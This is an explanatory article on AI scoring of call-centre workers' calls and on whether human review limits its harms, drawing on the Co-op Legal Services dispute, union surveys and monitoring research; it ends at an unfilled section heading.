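# AI scoring of call-centre workers and the use of human review to limit its harms

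## How call-centre work is scored and where the scores go

AI scoring software transcribes a call-centre worker's calls and grades each one against a list of questions about how the worker dealt with the customer. Employers graded calls long before this software existed, but they relied on people, who got through only a small share of them. Language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text) can answer questions about a transcript for a fraction of a cent, so an employer can now grade every call. Employers can use the grades in appraisals, bonus decisions and disciplinary cases. Much of the debate is about whether a person should check the grades before the employer acts on them, and whether such checks do any good.

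Over 4% of Britain's working population has a call-centre job, according to Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe's *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace* (2026). Call centres have also long been a testing ground for algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or reward work that a supervisor would otherwise direct. Dencik and colleagues see this more as an intensification of older methods than a break with them, and the history of call grading mostly supports their view.

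### Grading by hand

Call centres check calls through a process called quality assurance, or QA. A supervisor picks a few recordings, listens to them and fills in a scorecard, a fixed list of questions with marks for each answer. *AI Coach Assist*, a paper from the business phone software company Dialpad (Laskar, Chen and colleagues, 2023), gives "did the agent greet the customer by name" as a typical question. ("Agent" is the industry's word for the worker.) The supervisor then passes the marks and some comments to the worker.

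The questions can be exacting. At the contact centre of USAGov, the US government's public information service, a worker who refers a caller to another agency must give that agency's phone number and opening hours. A worker who gives the number but not the hours has handled an "incomplete call", according to USAGov's *Creating a blueprint for quality* (2024).

Call centres record far more calls than they have time to review. In the survey of 215 British managers behind ContactBabel's *The 2026 UK Contact Centre Decision-Makers' Guide* (2026), 96% record calls, and two thirds of those record every call. Although 78% of the large centres have a dedicated quality team, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) say in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* that human evaluators typically audit less than 5% of calls. They work at Observe.AI,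 which sells call-scoring software and so has an interest in this figure, but older figures from elsewhere agree. In 1979 GAO, the US government's audit office, described a Social Security Administration plan to monitor about 10,000 of the million calls the agency received each month, or 1%. Robinson's *Most Contact Centres Monitor Less Than Six Calls Per Agent Every Month* reports a 2013 trade poll of 115 respondents, 67% of whom checked six calls or fewer per worker per month.

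### One call through an automated system

Suppose Ana works for an invented company, Calder Broadband. A customer rings because his bill includes £60 for a router he sent back. Ana gives her name and the company's, takes his postcode and date of birth, finds the returned router in the warehouse records, removes the charge, tells him the refund will take five days and says goodbye. The phone system records the whole seven-minute call.

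Speech-to-text software then turns the recording into a transcript, and in the first line it makes a mistake: "Calder Broadband" comes out as "called a broadband". The transcript goes to a language model along with the scorecard. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging*, print generic templates for this step. The input is a transcript, one or more questions and the permitted answers, here yes and no, and the model has to return one of the permitted answers. For Ana's call the result might look like this:

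| Scorecard question | Marks available | Model's answer | Marks earned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did the agent give their own name and the company's? | 10 | No | 0 |
| Did the agent verify the customer's identity? | 20 | Yes | 20 |
| Did the agent resolve the customer's problem? | 40 | Yes | 40 |
| Did the agent say when the refund would arrive? | 20 | Yes | 20 |
| Did the agent close the call properly? | 10 | Yes | 10 |

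The software adds up the marks and gives Ana 90 out of 100, when she should have had 100. The weights follow an example in *Amazon Connect Customer now supports points-based scoring in performance evaluations* (2026), from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, which sells the call-centre system Amazon Connect. The example gives 40 points for resolving the problem, 20 for meeting compliance requirements and 10 for a proper greeting. Managers choose the weights, so a score reflects the employer's priorities as well as the worker's conduct.

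The transcript is limited evidence for the 40 marks for resolving the problem. It shows that a refund was promised, but the billing system shows whether the money arrived. AWS's *Evaluate performance using generative AI (preview)* advises employers to give the AI only questions that the transcript alone can settle, and to avoid highly subjective ones such as "Was the agent attentive during the call?" Still, the questions that Laskar and colleagues collected from working call centres in 2023 include whether the customer was happy and whether the worker showed "proper empathy statements".

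The 2026 test by Laskar and colleagues measured how often 22 models answered scoring questions correctly. Most were small or cheap models that a company could afford to run on every call. The models answered 1,036 service-quality questions about 187 real conversations, and 2,938 questions about whether a worker had completed a particular step, such as checking identity. The best model on each set matched the stored answer about 88% of the time. Nobody documented how people had produced the stored answers, so some mismatches may be errors in the answer key. Taken at face value, 88% means that a ten-question scorecard contains 1.2 wrong answers on average. If the errors are independent, only about 28% of scorecards have no errors.

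Some of the models return a probability with each answer. For three of them, answers with a probability of at least 90% were right 91–96% of the time on these two tasks, so an employer could accept those answers and send the rest to a person or a stronger model. The team recommends human review before any consequential use. Cost is not much of an obstacle to scoring everything, because the models available as online services cost between $0.09 and $1.73 per thousand classification requests at November 2026 prices.

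The model can also write a coaching note on what Ana did well and what she should improve. Here the note would include advice to name the company when she answers the phone, even though she did. Her 90 then counts towards the averages for Ana and her team on her manager's dashboard, which also shows a trend over time. Anyone who opens the transcript can still see the garbled line.

### Where the scores go

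Coaching is the mildest use of the scores. In *Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center*, Christl (2023) reviewed several thousand pages of software documentation, mostly from the vendor Genesys, and found dashboards and alerts that help supervisors identify "outliers" and set up coaching sessions with them. The same products can show performance figures to a whole group on a wallboard or tie money to a worker's ratings. Christl notes that the documentation shows what employers could do with a product, and that it remains unclear how they use it.

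Call centres can rank workers without AI. At USAGov's contact centre, human analysts grade the calls, and each month the quality team ranks the workers by score so that the contractor who employs them can "take action" on the bottom performers and recognise the top ones. The contract also requires an overall score of at least 94. If Calder Broadband required that score of each worker, and the speech-to-text software garbled the company's name on every call Ana took, she could never reach it.

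Rankings and targets can easily come to affect pay and discipline. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues write that evaluation scores directly influence pay, promotion and careers. Union representatives in British call centres told Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, that scores affect the variable part of workers' pay. Some employers in Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* used AI call assessments only for coaching, and their workers could follow the suggestions that made sense and ignore the others. Other employers used the assessments directly in performance evaluations, where the context of the call tended to get lost. A survey report on American call-centre workers, Doellgast and O'Brady's *Making Call Center Jobs Better* (2020), links lower stress to monitoring that managers use to develop workers rather than discipline them. This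 is a correlation, and well-run workplaces may both choose coaching and be less stressful for other reasons.

What a person does between the score and its consequence varies as well, and three arrangements cover most of the possibilities.

In an *automatic effect*, an AI score changes pay, ranking or discipline without a person deciding. For example, Ana's 90 goes into a bonus formula and her bonus shrinks. The feature described in AWS's *Amazon Connect Contact Lens now automates agent performance evaluations using generative AI* (2024) can supply grades for such a formula by filling in and submitting evaluations of any or all of a worker's calls. Submitting an evaluation doesn't affect pay unless the employer links the two.

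With a *score shown to a manager*, the AI grades the call and a person decides what happens next. AWS's preview guide describes a small-scale version. A manager presses a button beside a scorecard question, and the software selects an answer and shows the parts of the transcript it is based on. The manager can then change the answer.

In a *call recommendation*, the AI selects calls for a person to review and grade, and shows no score. For example, the 2023 prototype by Laskar and colleagues gives managers a list of calls that probably need feedback on a given type of question. The team left out the score because managers might have used it to evaluate workers. With such a system, Ana's call might appear in a list of calls with suspect greetings, and her manager would play the first ten seconds, hear "Calder Broadband" and pass the call.

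The manager in that last example is doing *human review*, which means listening to a call or reading its transcript and judging it, with the power to reject what the AI suggested. A call recommendation cannot produce a grade without human review, but a score shown to a manager can, because a manager who looks at a monthly average and approves the bonus list has made a decision without reviewing any calls. The two managers may look much alike in written records.

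### Why score every call?

There is a good case for automation, starting with how little anyone can learn from a handful of calls. AWS's *Amazon Connect now provides metrics on completion of agent performance evaluations* (2025) gives five evaluations per worker per month as an example of a company policy. Suppose a worker handles 90% of her calls well and a supervisor judges five of them picked at random. The chance that all five are good is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so she has about a 41% chance of failing at least one. Her pass rate for the month will be either 100% or at most 80%, never her true rate of 90%.

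Comparisons between workers fare no better. Put her beside a colleague who handles only 70% of calls well and judge five calls from each. The weaker worker comes out ahead in about 10% of months and level in another 24%, so roughly one month in three the ranking fails to put the better worker on top. Rare disasters mostly escape as well. If 2% of a worker's calls go badly wrong, five random calls will include none of them about 90% of the time. ContactBabel makes this point without the arithmetic: most of the benefit of QA comes from finding the best and worst calls, and a small random sample is unlikely to contain either. (A software vendor sponsored that chapter of the guide, but the arithmetic holds regardless.)

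Supervisors also disagree with one another. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues list inconsistency and evaluator bias among the faults of manual review, and the industry works to limit both. USAGov's supervisors and analysts meet every week to compare how they would mark the same calls. AWS has a feature for running such sessions, and ContactBabel recommends that centres regularly have a second person re-check scored calls. If a single model applied the same criteria to every worker, scores would no longer depend on whether a worker's supervisor was strict or lenient. According to Pannini and Benassi, British call centres justified the change to AI scoring as a more consistent and objective assessment based on all of a worker's calls.

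Scoring more calls fixes the sampling problem. The typical chance error in a pass rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of calls. For the worker whose true rate is 90%, that is 13 percentage points with five calls and 1.3 points with 500. These errors are random, so they raise the score in some months and lower it in others, and they average out as more calls are scored.

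Scoring more calls does not correct for Ana's lost greeting marks. If the software garbles the company's name every time she says it, she loses 10 marks on every call, and her average cannot rise above 90. This is systematic error, meaning error in the same direction each time. The expected squared error of a score averaged over n calls is b² + s²/n, where b is the systematic error and s² is the variance from call to call. Increasing n shrinks s²/n but leaves b² unchanged.

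The effect of an error depends on which workers it affects. If the software garbles the name for everybody at Calder Broadband, the ranking stays the same and only a fixed target such as 94 becomes unfair. If it garbles the name for Ana but not for the colleague at the next desk, he appears to be 10 marks better than her. A sensible manager might attribute that gap to luck after five calls but not after 500, so a larger sample makes the false difference more convincing.

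Human graders also make systematic errors, and a harsh supervisor can mark down a whole team for years. But a weekly meeting may reveal the harshness, and a worker who changes teams gets a different supervisor. A model's systematic errors affect every worker it scores, whichever team they are on. However, an employer that looks for these errors can correct any it finds for everyone at once.

Critics of scoring every call worry that the scores may be wrong, as Ana's was, and wrong more often for some workers than for others, for example because of an accent or a name. They also worry that a worker has no unwatched moments, and that a bad afternoon a sample would probably have missed goes on her record. She may not know the questions, the weights or why she lost a mark. If she spots a mistake, there may be nobody with both the authority and the time to correct it.

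## Co-op Legal Services: an AI score for every call

Several of these worries arose at Co-op Legal Services, a British business that writes wills and handles probate, the legal process of dealing with the money and possessions of someone who has died. It is owned by the Co-op, a member-owned group best known for food shops and funerals. On 8 October 2026 the Guardian reported that the law business was using AI to record, analyse and score its workers' calls with customers, and that a whistleblower had called the system "oppressive and dystopian".

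### What the system does

*Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (Rose, 2026) summarises the Guardian's account and adds the company's response. The AI system, which comes from OpenAI, assesses more than 50 aspects of each call, gives the call a percentage score and provides managers with pass and fail marks, which they use to analyse workers' performance.

The calls are with people who want advice about probate, wills and estates. Dozens of workers take them, according to Tech Times UK's *You Are Being Watched* (2026). The monitoring had begun a couple of months before the story, so in about August 2026. Some workers spend several hours a day on monitored calls. Managers use the data partly to look for ways to increase sales.

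A Co-op spokesman told Rose that AI "allows us to review all customer conversations" and helps the company coach and develop its staff, so nobody disputes that the system covers every call. The Guardian reported the number of criteria, the percentage and the sales use, which the company neither confirmed nor denied in the statements that Rose and Tech Times UK quote.

It is unclear whether "pass" and "fail" apply to each of the 50 aspects, to the call as a whole or to both. This matters because a couple of scoring errors could fail a whole call. Suppose all 50 aspects count equally and a call needs 90% to pass. A worker who gets 46 right scores 92% and passes. If the AI wrongly fails her on two of those, she scores 88% and the call fails.

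The Co-op has published no accuracy figure, but two wrong marks in 50 would not be surprising. The best models in Laskar and colleagues' test were right 88% of the time, which would mean about six wrong marks on a 50-item scorecard. A system that was right 99% of the time would still make at least one mistake on about 40% of calls if its errors were independent.

There is also no public account of what the Co-op told its workers before it switched the system on. The workers may have received the full list of criteria and their weights, or just a short announcement.

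People were checking calls at Co-op Legal Services before the company introduced the AI. In its 2024 job advert *Legal Quality Auditor*, Co-op sought a qualified private client solicitor, or someone with equivalent experience, to listen to estate-planning calls, check that clients received accurate legal information and the best product for them, and give feedback and training where the calls fell short. If the auditor still does this work, some calls get expert human review whatever the AI does. But a few auditors could listen to only a fraction of the calls at a business this size. Legal Futures' *Huge growth in income and profit at Co-op Legal Services* reports that its turnover reached £84 million in 2024 and that it describes itself as the largest regulated provider of wills in the UK.

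### The objections and the Co-op's reply

The worker whom the Guardian quoted anonymously objected that the system monitors "absolutely every word", which the worker said is "different from occasionally being listened to for compliance purposes". The worker also said the monitoring created distrust and called it the thin end of the wedge.

In bdnews24's *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026), John Chadfield, a national officer at the Communication Workers Union, makes a different complaint: "Unaccountable computer systems should not be people's managers." CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU response to government consultation on workplace monitoring technologies* (2026) summarises a submission his union made later that month. The union argues that monitoring technologies undermine trust, damage health and increase sickness absence, at a significant cost to employers.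 The submission is about monitoring in general, with examples from the postal, telecoms, tech and financial services sectors, and adds no evidence about the Co-op.

The Co-op replied that it did not recognise the criticism. It called the AI a "key aspect of our quality assurance processes", but said the AI was a support tool, not a decision-maker.

This reply addresses Chadfield's complaint. If managers really make the decisions, then a computer system isn't anybody's manager. But it doesn't help the anonymous worker, because the system would still analyse every word they said, however wisely a manager used the results. The worker dislikes what the Co-op gives as its main argument for the system, that it covers all conversations. More human review wouldn't help either, since it would add a human listener to some of the calls. Nor would a system that only recommended calls to managers, if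 it had to analyse every call to choose them.

The company also told Rose that it had received no formal complaints or grievances about the system, and that a recent staff survey contained no negative reference to it. This is some evidence against widespread anger, and there is little published evidence for it. Rose mentions only one whistleblower and one anonymous member of staff, who could be the same person. But the system was only about two months old, and workers who already distrust their employer may not want to file a named grievance. The survey is also weak evidence unless it took place after the launch and asked about monitoring.

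### What "support tool" would have to mean

As reported, the Co-op's system shows a score to a manager. The company calls it a support tool, which could mean only that the software never issues a warning or changes a bonus by itself. On that reading, a manager could still act on a score without listening to the call. To reassure the workers, the Co-op would have to mean more than that, and four details would settle whether it does.

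Managers can't listen to every call before they accept its AI marks. An undated Co-op job advert, *Probate Consultant Team Leader*, describes a manager who has up to ten sales consultants and also holds about four customer meetings a week. If each consultant spent three hours a day on the phone, a team of ten would produce 30 hours of recordings daily, but the team leader works only seven and a half hours a day. So when the spokesman says that the Co-op can "review" all conversations, he must mostly mean analysis by the AI.

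The Co-op could make a narrower, practical promise that nobody will use a mark in an appraisal, a bonus decision or a disciplinary case until a manager has listened to the relevant part of the call. Most marks would never be used in these ways, so the listening would take hours a month rather than hours a day. The promise would still give workers meaningful protection, because managers would listen to the calls that could hurt them.

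The rate at which managers change the AI's marks would also be informative, though hard to interpret alone. If managers change 1% of the marks they review, the AI may be very accurate or the managers may be approving its marks without properly checking them. The Co-op could find out by having managers grade a sample of calls without seeing the AI's marks. Suppose they disagreed with the AI on 8% of items when they graded blind, but changed only 1% when they could see its marks. Some of the 8% would be ordinary disagreement between managers, which a second blind grader could measure. The rest would be mistakes that managers miss when they see the AI's marks first.

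The effect of human review also depends on whether unreviewed marks count towards a worker's average. Suppose they do, and a worker takes 100 calls in a month and deserves full marks on all of them, but the AI wrongly fails her on the same item every time. With 50 equally weighted items, each call scores 98%. Her manager listens to five of the calls, spots the mistake and restores the marks, which raises her average to 98.1%. Although the manager has done everything anyone could ask of a reviewer, the AI's uncorrected scores for the other 95 calls still make up almost all of the average.

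The Co-op could avoid this by averaging only the reviewed calls, but it would then be judging people on five calls a month again, and a few unlucky calls could distort their scores. A better solution is to treat the five identical corrections as evidence that the item is faulty, and to correct or remove it on all 100 calls. Someone would have to collect managers' corrections and act on them, and the Co-op has not said whether anyone does.

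Finally, workers may or may not be able to appeal. An appeal is of little use unless the worker can see the mark and the passage it is based on, and can reach someone with the authority to change it. A formal grievance is a clumsy way to dispute two percentage points, so the absence of grievances doesn't show that workers accept their marks. Pannini and Benassi found that workers elsewhere in Britain felt less negative about such tools where managers could correct the AI's mistakes and workers could challenge scores.

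The company's published statements don't settle any of the four points. The closest is its assurance that "human judgement, accountability, care and kindness" remain at the heart of every client relationship, but that is a promise about how it treats clients. The company may well have good internal rules on all these points. Publishing them would take little effort and would answer the union better than repeating that the AI is not a decision-maker.

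### Sales and bereaved clients

According to the reports, managers use the data partly to increase sales, which matters particularly because many of the callers have just lost a relative. The reports don't list the 50 criteria, so we don't know whether any of them concern selling, and they contain no evidence that a worker pressed a bereaved client to buy anything. Managers could use the data to increase sales without scoring workers on selling, for example by comparing calls that led to a sale with calls that didn't.

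Selling is part of the work. The job in Co-op's *Sales and Services Advisor*, an advert that closed in April 2026, involved talking to the recently bereaved with empathy, meeting individual and team targets, and booking appointments with probate consultants "where a need is identified". The annual bonus depended partly on personal performance. Co-op's advert for the consultants' job, *Sales Executive*, closed that August and listed a base salary of £29,000 to £34,000 and average earnings of £47,000 with an uncapped bonus. On those figures, 28% to 38% of average earnings came on top of the base. Neither advert mentions AI scores, and there is no public evidence that the scores affect pay.

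If the scorecard did include sales items, their wording would matter a lot. In an invented example, a woman calls nine days after her husband's death. They owned their house as joint tenants, so it passes to her automatically, and he left a small bank account that the bank may release without probate. A good worker tells her that she may not need to pay for probate, suggests that she ring the bank first and invites her to call back if the bank refuses. A second worker expresses sympathy, describes the probate service, quotes the price and books an appointment.

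Now suppose that three of the 50 items ask whether the worker described the service, quoted the price and offered an appointment. The second worker can score 100% and the first at most 94%, although the first gave the better advice. These questions omit the condition in the Co-op's advert, "where a need is identified". The employer could restore it by allowing "not applicable" as an answer, or by asking whether the worker offered an appointment to a client who needed one. The AI would then have to judge the client's legal needs from a transcript, which is much harder than detecting an offer. If it made a mistake, the worker could lose marks or the client could lose money.

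Items about empathy have a similar weakness. A worker can pass "Did the agent express sympathy?" with a stock phrase in the first ten seconds, while a plain transcript may not show that she stayed quiet while the client cried.

A scorecard can also protect clients from pressure to buy. The Co-op could use it to check on every call whether the worker mentioned that people can apply for probate themselves, or whether the worker stopped selling after the client said no. Consultants already have a financial reason to push, because a large part of their earnings comes from bonuses, and an AI that checks every call could find the worst cases.

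## British telecoms and finance call centres: scores, pay and appeals

The evidence in the Co-op dispute comes largely from one or two anonymous workers. Two days before that story broke, Pannini and Benassi, who study employment at the universities of Greenwich and Bologna, published findings from a much larger group. In November 2025 they surveyed more than 700 workers in British telecoms and finance call centres. They also interviewed union representatives across eight call centres. Their short article gives one percentage from the survey and no response rate, and most of the other findings seem to come from the interviews.

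### Scores that nobody explains

The only percentage in the article is 81.3%, the share of workers under constant voice recording. This recording typically includes sentiment analysis, which is software that infers feelings or attitude from the words or sound of a call. The share of workers whose calls are analysed this way is therefore probably a little lower, but the article doesn't include that figure.

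Some workers said their scores had dropped since the software arrived, and they didn't know why. Suppose Ana's supervisor used to sample her calls and gave them 92 on average, and the software now gives her 84. The software may be making mistakes, the supervisor may have been generous, or Ana's calls may have got worse. If the supervisor grades some of her recent calls blind and they average 92 again, the marking has changed rather than her work. A bonus threshold of 90, which she used to clear, is then harder to reach even though nobody decided to raise it.

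Managers and software developers typically reassure workers that the software analyses only the technical content of a conversation. Many of the representatives doubted this and were concerned that it might also assess tone. Many also suggested that it might be sensitive to accents and put neurodiverse workers at a disadvantage. Even if the reassurance were true, it would only partly answer these concerns. Software that analyses a transcript can't detect a flat voice, but an accent can still cause transcription errors like the one that lost Ana her greeting marks, and an autistic worker's blunt phrasing will still appear in the transcript. Confirming the representatives' suspicions would take tests on calls that differ only in the worker's accent or manner.

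The representatives also said that sentiment-related measures can affect up to 40% of a worker's variable pay. If a worker earns £2,000 a month plus a bonus of up to £300, that is at most £120, or about 5% of the most she can earn. That is still a lot to lose for reasons that nobody can explain to her, and Pannini and Benassi describe the software as a source of considerable stress.

### Challenging a score

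In some of the call centres, workers can ask a manager to review a call that the AI scored badly, but in others a review is hard to get. Workers appeared to feel less negative about the tools where they could challenge scores more easily and a manager could correct the AI's mistakes. Pannini and Benassi call managers' ability to correct mistakes a key factor in how fair workers think the process is.

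This is some of the most direct evidence on how call-centre workers regard human review of AI scores, but it compares only eight workplaces, so one unusually good or bad employer could account for much of the pattern. An employer that lets workers appeal may also train them better, set easier targets or have a stronger union. Dencik and colleagues, who studied telecoms call centres in Britain and Greece, argue that researchers who want to understand how workers experience algorithmic management should put less weight on the technology. If they're right, workers may mind the software less at a well-run call centre whether or not they can appeal.

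The representatives were also describing other people's feelings, and an appeals process may change which feelings they hear about. A worker who gets a bad score and cannot appeal may well take it to her union representative, while one who can appeal takes it to her manager first. Representatives at a call centre with an appeals process would therefore hear fewer complaints, even if workers there were just as unhappy as those without one.

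In *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management*, Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues (2026) pooled 73 samples with 24,578 people and found that algorithmic decisions were associated with lower ratings of fairness and trust. The association depended partly on the extent of the decision. A manager's involvement would therefore plausibly matter to call-centre workers. But the studies cover job applicants as well as employees, and being turned down for a job is quite different from losing marks on a call.

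Even if appeals make workers feel better, they may correct few scores. Suppose the AI wrongly fails 500 calls in a month. Workers notice 100 of these mistakes and appeal against 50, and managers correct 40. The workers who won have good reason to think the process is fair, but 460 calls still have the wrong score. Workers can only appeal against mistakes they notice, and they notice few if they can't see the criteria. Not being able to see them was a common complaint in the interviews.

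Appeals also correct only the errors that lower a worker's score, since nobody appeals against a mark that is too high. If two workers handle their calls equally well and the AI makes the same mistakes in scoring both, the one who appeals will end up with the higher average. That is harmless when managers use scores for coaching, but if they use them to rank workers for a bonus, who gets it depends partly on who is more willing to appeal.

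The manager who hears the appeal also has to be able to judge the score. It's easy to check whether Ana named her company, because the manager can play the greeting. But suppose the software gives her 48 out of 100 for sentiment on a call where she had to refuse a refund. The manager hears a polite refusal and an angry customer, but can't tell whether the software lowered the score because of Ana's words, her voice or the customer's anger. According to Pannini and Benassi, many managers appear to have only a limited understanding of how the algorithms work. Such a manager can accept or reject the 48, but can't tell Ana how to do better.

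An employer could test appeals by introducing them for a randomly chosen half of its teams. It could then compare how workers in the two groups felt about the software and count how many wrong marks managers had corrected.

### What American workers reported

Call-centre workers distrusted monitoring well before language models could grade their calls. In December 2017, Virginia Doellgast of Cornell University and Sean O'Brady of McMaster University surveyed members of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), an American union. Their report, *Making call center jobs better*, uses 2,199 responses. About 70% of respondents felt that managers used monitoring information mainly for discipline, and about 30% agreed that it helped them develop their skills. Over 70% thought their performance measures were unreasonable.

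The workers thought better of their supervisors. About 68% said their supervisor treated them with respect, and 54% said they got helpful feedback. Workers who trust their supervisor more than the measures may well welcome the supervisor's power to overrule a score, which fits what Pannini and Benassi heard in Britain.

In the survey, 77% of respondents reported high or very high personal stress, and over half had at some time received a prescription for a stress- or anxiety-related condition. But only about 5% of the union's call-centre members at the companies involved responded, and workers under strain may have been more likely to reply. The stress could also have had causes other than monitoring. Around 80% of respondents said that customers often blamed them for things beyond their control, and close to 80% thought layoffs were likely.

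Comparisons within the survey are more useful than the totals. Stress was higher among workers whose variable pay depended on their own performance, and lower among those whose variable pay depended on their team's. This is relevant to the British finding about pay, because a sentiment score that affects an individual's bonus ties pay to individual performance, the arrangement associated with more stress. At the two companies with the least stress, about a third of respondents reported very high stress, compared with over 60% at most of the others. The less stressful employers favoured coaching over discipline, but their workers also received more training and were less afraid of layoffs, so it is unclear from the survey how much the coaching helped.

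In 2023 nearly 3,000 CWA call-centre members answered a survey that the union ran with Cornell and McMaster, and majorities said their employers used a wide variety of AI tools. *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*, by the union's secretary-treasurer, Ameenah Salaam, summarised the results for a group of US senators. Most respondents said that automated feedback tools had a negative effect on stress, and similar shares felt that the tools didn't make work fairer or easier and didn't improve customer service. Salaam gives few figures and was arguing for the union's position, but she also reports that tools for training and for finding product and customer information had a positive effect on job satisfaction. These workers therefore objected mostly to software that watched and corrected them, rather than to AI in general.

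Some of those complaints closely resemble the British ones. Workers of colour told the union about bias in systems that are supposed to judge empathy, and others said the systems failed to recognise certain pronunciations. Workers also described scripts that recommended solutions against company policy, so a worker could be disciplined for following them. The policies the union asked for included a right to appeal to a human against AI decisions that affect workers.

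Such a right may do little for a worker whose employer already wants to dismiss her. Isaacs (2026), in *Angry callers, complex calls*, interviewed O'Brady about union workplaces where an employer must show just cause for a dismissal. When a manager brought up one bad call, the union could once answer that the worker had had a bad week but good figures for the year. Now, O'Brady said, managers can search AI-made transcripts for every error by someone they want to dismiss, perhaps because she complained about conditions or took a lot of leave. Arbitrators look at the evidence and often don't see that the employer singled her out.

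Some rough numbers show why this works. If a worker takes 30 calls a day for 220 days a year, and one in 200 goes badly, she has 33 bad calls on record out of 6,600. A supervisor who sampled five calls a month would hear 60 a year and would probably find none of the 33. With transcripts of every call, the employer can produce all of them. Human review wouldn't protect her, because a conscientious reviewer would listen to the 33 calls and agree that each one was bad. She needs to show that her colleagues make mistakes at the same rate, which she can't do unless her union can see their records. O'Brady doesn't say how often employers do this, but they need only transcripts, which many already have.

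### Employers' reasons, and the evidence on stress and performance

Besides consistency, employers have another argument for scoring every call. It makes it easier to spot recurring problems and the training that would fix them. Suppose 40 workers give the same wrong answer in 300 of the 2,000 calls about a new phone tariff. A supervisor who heard one of those calls would probably coach one worker, but an employer that could see all 300 would realise that it had explained the tariff badly to everybody.

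Some evidence suggests that more frequent assessment improves calls. *The Invisible Eye*, a paper in *Personnel Psychology*, reports a field study in which workers did better on call-quality measures when their assessments were closer together. This is an association, so the shorter gaps may not have caused the better results. Workers may also improve on what their employer measures without improving much on the rest.

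The average benefit of monitoring is close to zero across many workplaces and laboratory tasks. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples from 63 studies and expressed each result as a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship.

| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
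| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as deliberately working less | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

A correlation of 0.11 is small. If an employer monitored half its workers, and we compared one monitored worker with one unmonitored worker, both picked at random, the monitored one would be the more stressed about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. (This assumes that stress follows a bell curve in both groups.)

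The averages combine very different results from laboratories and real jobs. In laboratory studies, where a student might do a dull task for a few minutes, the correlation between monitoring and stress was zero. In field studies it was 0.16. The correlation was 0.27 where the monitoring system gave people feedback, which would raise the 56% to about 65%, and −0.02 where it didn't. Monitoring was also more strongly correlated with lower job satisfaction where it included feedback (−0.31) than where it didn't (−0.10). AI call scoring is monitoring with feedback in a real job, so the larger figures are probably a better guide to its effects, but they are less certain than the overall averages because studies with and without feedback also differed in other ways.

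An earlier paper, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), also found more stress among monitored workers, with a correlation of 0.19 across studies that compared monitored people with unmonitored ones. The correlation with stress did not differ significantly with the purpose of the monitoring, what the employer monitored or whether data collection was continuous. This draft also found a small positive correlation with task performance, 0.11, but the version published later found no gain in performance. Workers had more positive attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive, which is a reason to show them the scoring criteria even if doing so leaves their stress unchanged.

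Neither team could determine whether monitoring for coaching is less stressful than monitoring for discipline. Ravid and colleagues found no studies that measured stress under monitoring meant for development, and Siegel and colleagues found too few to analyse. The reasonable belief that coaching is less stressful rests mostly on surveys like the American one. The result on feedback is a reason not to assume this, because a coaching note on every call is also feedback from a monitoring system.

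All of this research has limited bearing on the British call centres. Half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues used date from 2009 or earlier, and even the latest, from 2022, came before employers could have a language model grade every call. Many of the studies compare monitoring with no monitoring, whereas a call centre that buys AI scoring has usually been checking a few calls per worker for years. Going from a few checked calls to all of them could add more stress than introducing monitoring for the first time, because workers no longer have any unwatched calls, or less, because they are already used to monitoring. Still, the research on electronic monitoring gives little support to employers who expect AI scoring to improve performance, and they should measure the results themselves.

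### Consultation

Workers and their representatives told Pannini and Benassi that they worried about wrong scores and also wanted a say in whether and how employers used the software. In many cases employers consulted them only after deciding to adopt it, which left them little room to influence how it would affect performance management, rewards or discipline.

The timing affects appeals. If an employer buys software that shows a sentiment score but can't show which words produced it, and then agrees with the union that workers may appeal, the manager will have nothing to check. A union involved earlier could have asked for a product that displays the relevant passage and lets a manager change the mark. Meeting that request is expensive once the employer has signed the contract.

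Unions elsewhere have had more influence. In March 2025 the outsourcing company Konecta Italia and the communications union SLC-CGIL signed Italy's first company-level agreement on AI. Partnership on AI's *How an Italian trade union won AI protections for call center workers* attributes the union's leverage partly to Italian laws that require negotiation over new technology. *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* compares contact centres at two similar telecoms companies in Germany and Norway, where worker representatives used their established rights to protect workers' privacy.

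American unions have to win such terms one contract at a time. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) reports that about 38% of union members surveyed said their contract had at least one provision on automated management or surveillance. The most common provision requires the employer to tell workers that it uses such tools. This is better than nothing, but workers who know about a score may still be unable to change it.

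Some contracts go further. The CWA's call-centre agreements reduce monitoring and reserve it for coaching, according to Salaam, and O'Brady told Isaacs of one union agreement that forbids using keyword searches to track calls. Unlike an appeal, a rule against using scores for discipline protects a worker even if neither she nor her manager notices a mistake, because a wrong score can't lead to a warning. A ban on keyword searches would also make it harder to compile a file of 33 bad calls.

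O'Brady's team also studied cases in Germany and Italy where employers are allowed to monitor teams but not individuals. An employer could still learn from team results that workers were explaining the new tariff wrongly, and retrain everyone. No worker would lose a bonus because the software misheard her accent, although a team with many such workers might still look worse than it was. The employer could not identify an individual who needed help unless a supervisor listened to calls. O'Brady said managers often agree with team-only monitoring because it encourages professionalism and avoids some of the costs of unhealthy work, but that it works best where workers have strong legal rights and well-organised unions.

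## An audit of 18 language models that score calls

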